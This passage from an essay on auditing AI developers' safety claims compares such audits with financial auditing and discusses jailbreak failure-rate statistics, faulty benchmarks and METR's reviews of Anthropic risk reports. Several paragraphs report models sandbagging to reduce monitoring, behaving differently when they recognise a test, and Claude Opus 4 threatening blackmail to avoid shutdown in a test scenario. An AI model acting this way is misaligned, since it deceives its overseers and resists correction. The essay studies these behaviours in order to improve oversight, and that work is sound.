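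Cotra accepts that publication has limits. METR explained its methods in its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but it did not publish its prompts or code. Some evidence may also be dangerous to publish. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic conceded that the company's redactions made METR's November findings on the speed of Anthropic's research harder to check. He defended the redactions partly on the grounds that the details could show other developers how to go faster. In such cases the public needs an auditor it trusts to read the evidence on its behalf.

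People who want audits now can also reply that an auditor can check facts and compliance without a mature science of loss of control. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology filters were off for contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. An auditor could have checked the logs much earlier to see whether the filters ran on every route into the model.

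Simple factual questions can also make a difficult test more informative. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the model's measured capabilities were not misleading.

The history of accounting gives some support to both sides. In 1933, when the profession had few written standards, American law began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public. In 1938, about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out not to exist. Its auditor had never inspected the inventory in the warehouses, because auditors normally took management's word for it. The following year, the profession told auditors to watch companies count their inventory and to write to customers to confirm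 their debts. Experience with auditing helped the profession develop standards, but until then investors relied on approvals that meant less than they thought.

Audits of facts and compliance therefore seem worth starting now, as long as nobody presents them as findings that a model is safe. They could also improve Cotra's plan. A developer that published far more evidence could still leave out its worst results, but an auditor could check the published data against the company's records.

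### What a financial auditor has

Suppose a developer states in its accounts that it owns $10 billion worth of chips. Accounting rules set out how to value them, so two auditors will use the same criteria. The developer is also specifically asserting that the chips exist, that it owns them, and that it has valued them properly. The auditor sets a materiality threshold, which is the size of error that could change a reader's decision. Many auditors start at about 5% of pre-tax profit, although the SEC warned in 1999 that a smaller error can matter, for instance if it turns a loss into a profit. The auditor then gives an opinion in standard wording, so investors can compare it with opinions on other companies.

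An auditor checking the claim that "our safeguards are robust" has no agreed rules that define "robust", and the claim could refer to the public model, a preview for business customers or every copy of the model. It is also harder to decide how large an error must be to count as material. An error of two percentage points hardly matters in a coding score of 60%. But if a developer reports that its filters stop 99.9% of dangerous requests and the true figure is 97.9%, 21 times as many requests get through.

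Financial auditors also examine estimates of quantities that nobody can measure exactly, such as how many of a bank's loans will go unpaid. They check the bank's data and methods to decide whether its estimate is reasonable. An AI auditor could treat a developer's risk estimate the same way, but there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to banks' decades of data on unpaid loans.

Accountants also offer different kinds of engagement, depending on how much evidence the client wants them to gather. Here is how each might work for a claim that a developer's biology filters ran on all public traffic in March:

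| Engagement | What the auditor does | What the auditor might report |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely | "In our opinion, the filters ran on all public traffic in March, in all material respects" |
| Limited assurance | Does less work, often mainly interviews and analysis of the figures | "Nothing has come to our attention that suggests they did not" |
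| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out steps agreed with the client beforehand | "We compared 500 requests with the filter logs and found entries for 498" |

A normal audit of a company's accounts gives investors reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. In limited assurance, the auditor reports only that "nothing has come to our attention", which is only as reassuring as the search was thorough. The typical conclusion at AAL-1, that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a danger, takes this weaker form.

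Agreed-upon procedures give no assurance. The auditor carries out the agreed steps and reports the findings, such as two missing log entries, and readers decide whether they matter. This suits a field without settled criteria, because the auditor doesn't have to claim more than anyone knows. But a developer could choose easy steps and advertise the result as an audit, so relying parties such as insurers or governments should help choose the steps.

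### Making a vague claim testable

Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's view that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". A developer could replace "our safeguards are robust" with something like this:

"Between 1 and 14 March, testers made 3,000 independent attempts to get the public version of our model to explain how to make a nerve agent. They used one published type of jailbreak and sent up to 20 messages per attempt. Two chemists read every conversation and found no answer that would have helped. We are 95% confident that attacks of this type succeed less than about 0.1% of the time."

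An auditor can check this version because the developer has stated which model it tested, the attack, the effort, the failure rate, the confidence and who decided what counted as a failure. Allowing 20 messages matters because people often extract harmful information gradually, as Anthropic points out.

The figure of 0.1% comes from the rule of three. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that 3,000 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is given by

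(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%.

The same shortcut works for any large number of trials. After 300 attacks without a success, the upper limit would be about 1%. If one of the 3,000 attacks had succeeded, the limit would rise to about 0.16%.

A limit of 0.1% may still be too high. If the true rate is 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would also need to show that it detects people who try repeatedly and closes their accounts.

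The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers had only 30 basic tricks and reworded each one 100 times. If all versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the 3,000 attempts count as only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10%. An auditor should therefore look at how the testers produced their attacks as well as how many they made.

The result applies only to attacks like those tested. A new kind of attack could work every time, even if the developer ran the test perfectly. A model that refused every chemistry question would pass the test, so Anthropic also recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests.

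### When an honest test misleads

Even a precise claim can mislead if the test behind it is faulty. SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can fix and extend real software, and in July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its public tasks were broken.

Suppose a model scores 58% on a test in which 30% of the tasks are broken. If the broken tasks reject every answer, the model solved 58 of every 70 sound tasks, or 83%. If they accept every answer, it solved only 28 of every 70, or 40%. An auditor who reran the test would get 58% again and could wrongly take this as confirmation. If the test measures a dangerous skill, tasks that reject correct answers will make the model look safer than it is. An auditor should have experts check a sample of the tasks before trusting the score.

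A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic has seen this in some scenarios. Anthropic also warned that a model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the evidence about its alignment.

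In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which means reasoning about what a test or its grader wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, so an auditor cannot correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse.

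OpenAI also found that models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use. This suggests that the tests are more reliable for comparing models than for deciding whether one is safe enough. But danger thresholds such as CB-2 require the second kind of judgement.

More realistic tests should help. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and asks different models to continue them. When the task involves software tools, another model simulates the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less pessimistic. He thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue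 a long-term goal, which would be the more worrying reason for cheating.

Tests can also exaggerate a danger. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional man's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. The test showed that the model could blackmail someone, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. That July, the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. A control for the blackmail test might use the same emails without the planned shutdown, to see whether the plan made a difference.

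It is harder to prove that a model cannot do something than that it can, partly because the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out an ability. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, but 50 will all fail only about 0.5% of the time. Better instructions, more computing power or extra training could also produce a success, and the testers may not know which of these would work.

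Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments to take harmful actions. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic considered the model "under-elicited" in this test, which undermined confidence in the result. Outside evaluators often have little time to do better. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

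An auditor can at least ask a developer to plot the model's score against the effort testers put in. If the score was still rising when the testers ran out of time, the results don't show that the model lacks the ability. If it levelled off well below the threshold, the claim is more credible, although the model may have been sandbagging or the testers may have missed a better approach.

### METR's October review

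Anthropic's August 2026 risk report addresses loss of control through eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Auditors can examine each claim separately, which is an improvement on a general statement that the models are safe. But many of the claims use words that readers may interpret differently. For example, the third is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is "very unlikely", and the sixth is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

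If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that such misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 75% chance that its harm is mitigated, the chance of unmitigated harm is 0.25%. If the same words mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%, or 18 times as high. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines such terms with numerical ranges, so that "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. With numbers, an auditor could check whether Anthropic's overall rating followed from its eight claims, though the underlying judgements wouldn't be any more accurate. The overall rating is also imprecise. Anthropic raised it from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and an auditor would need to know what separates the two.

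Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR in October. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without METR's new employee-like access, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review. METR made some minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

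*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that METR accepted that the risk was low but questioned Anthropic's methodology. METR's agreement about the risk is useful because its staff know the subject and had a chance to find holes in the argument. But they reviewed the reasoning and did not audit the records, so they could not have found a bad test result that Anthropic's staff had left out of the internal report.

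In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict on a different part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. AI auditors may often need to say that a company's conclusion is correct but its own evidence doesn't support it, and financial auditors have no standard opinion for this.

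In the same review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anyone with the survey forms could confirm this mistake. But experts might disagree about whether a survey of that size could support a judgement of "very low" risk.

### Which claims an auditor can verify today

Claims about measured capability are the easiest to verify, because an auditor can rerun the test and have experts check the tasks. The auditor can then be fairly sure whether the score is correct, but may still be unsure what it implies about how useful or dangerous the model is.

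Claims that a developer followed its own policy come next. If the policy requires a particular test before release, an auditor can look for the results and check their date. These claims rank lower because the developer holds the records and because some policies depend on estimates. For example, Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was too uncertain for an auditor to say whether the pace had doubled.

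Claims that safeguards work are harder to verify. An auditor can verify a failure rate for particular attacks, which is useful because many attackers will probably try known tricks. If a developer claims that its safeguards will stop every attack, one successful attack would disprove the claim, but an auditor can't confirm it.

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are the hardest of the four to verify, because a model can fail a test for many reasons. Narrowing the claim helps less here than it does for safeguards. An auditor could verify that ten biologists worked with a model for six weeks and failed to design a new weapon, but a government wants to know what a determined group could do with the model in a year. Anthropic's claim that unknown misalignment is very unlikely is even harder to verify, because an auditor would have to estimate the chance that everyone, including the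 auditor, had missed it.
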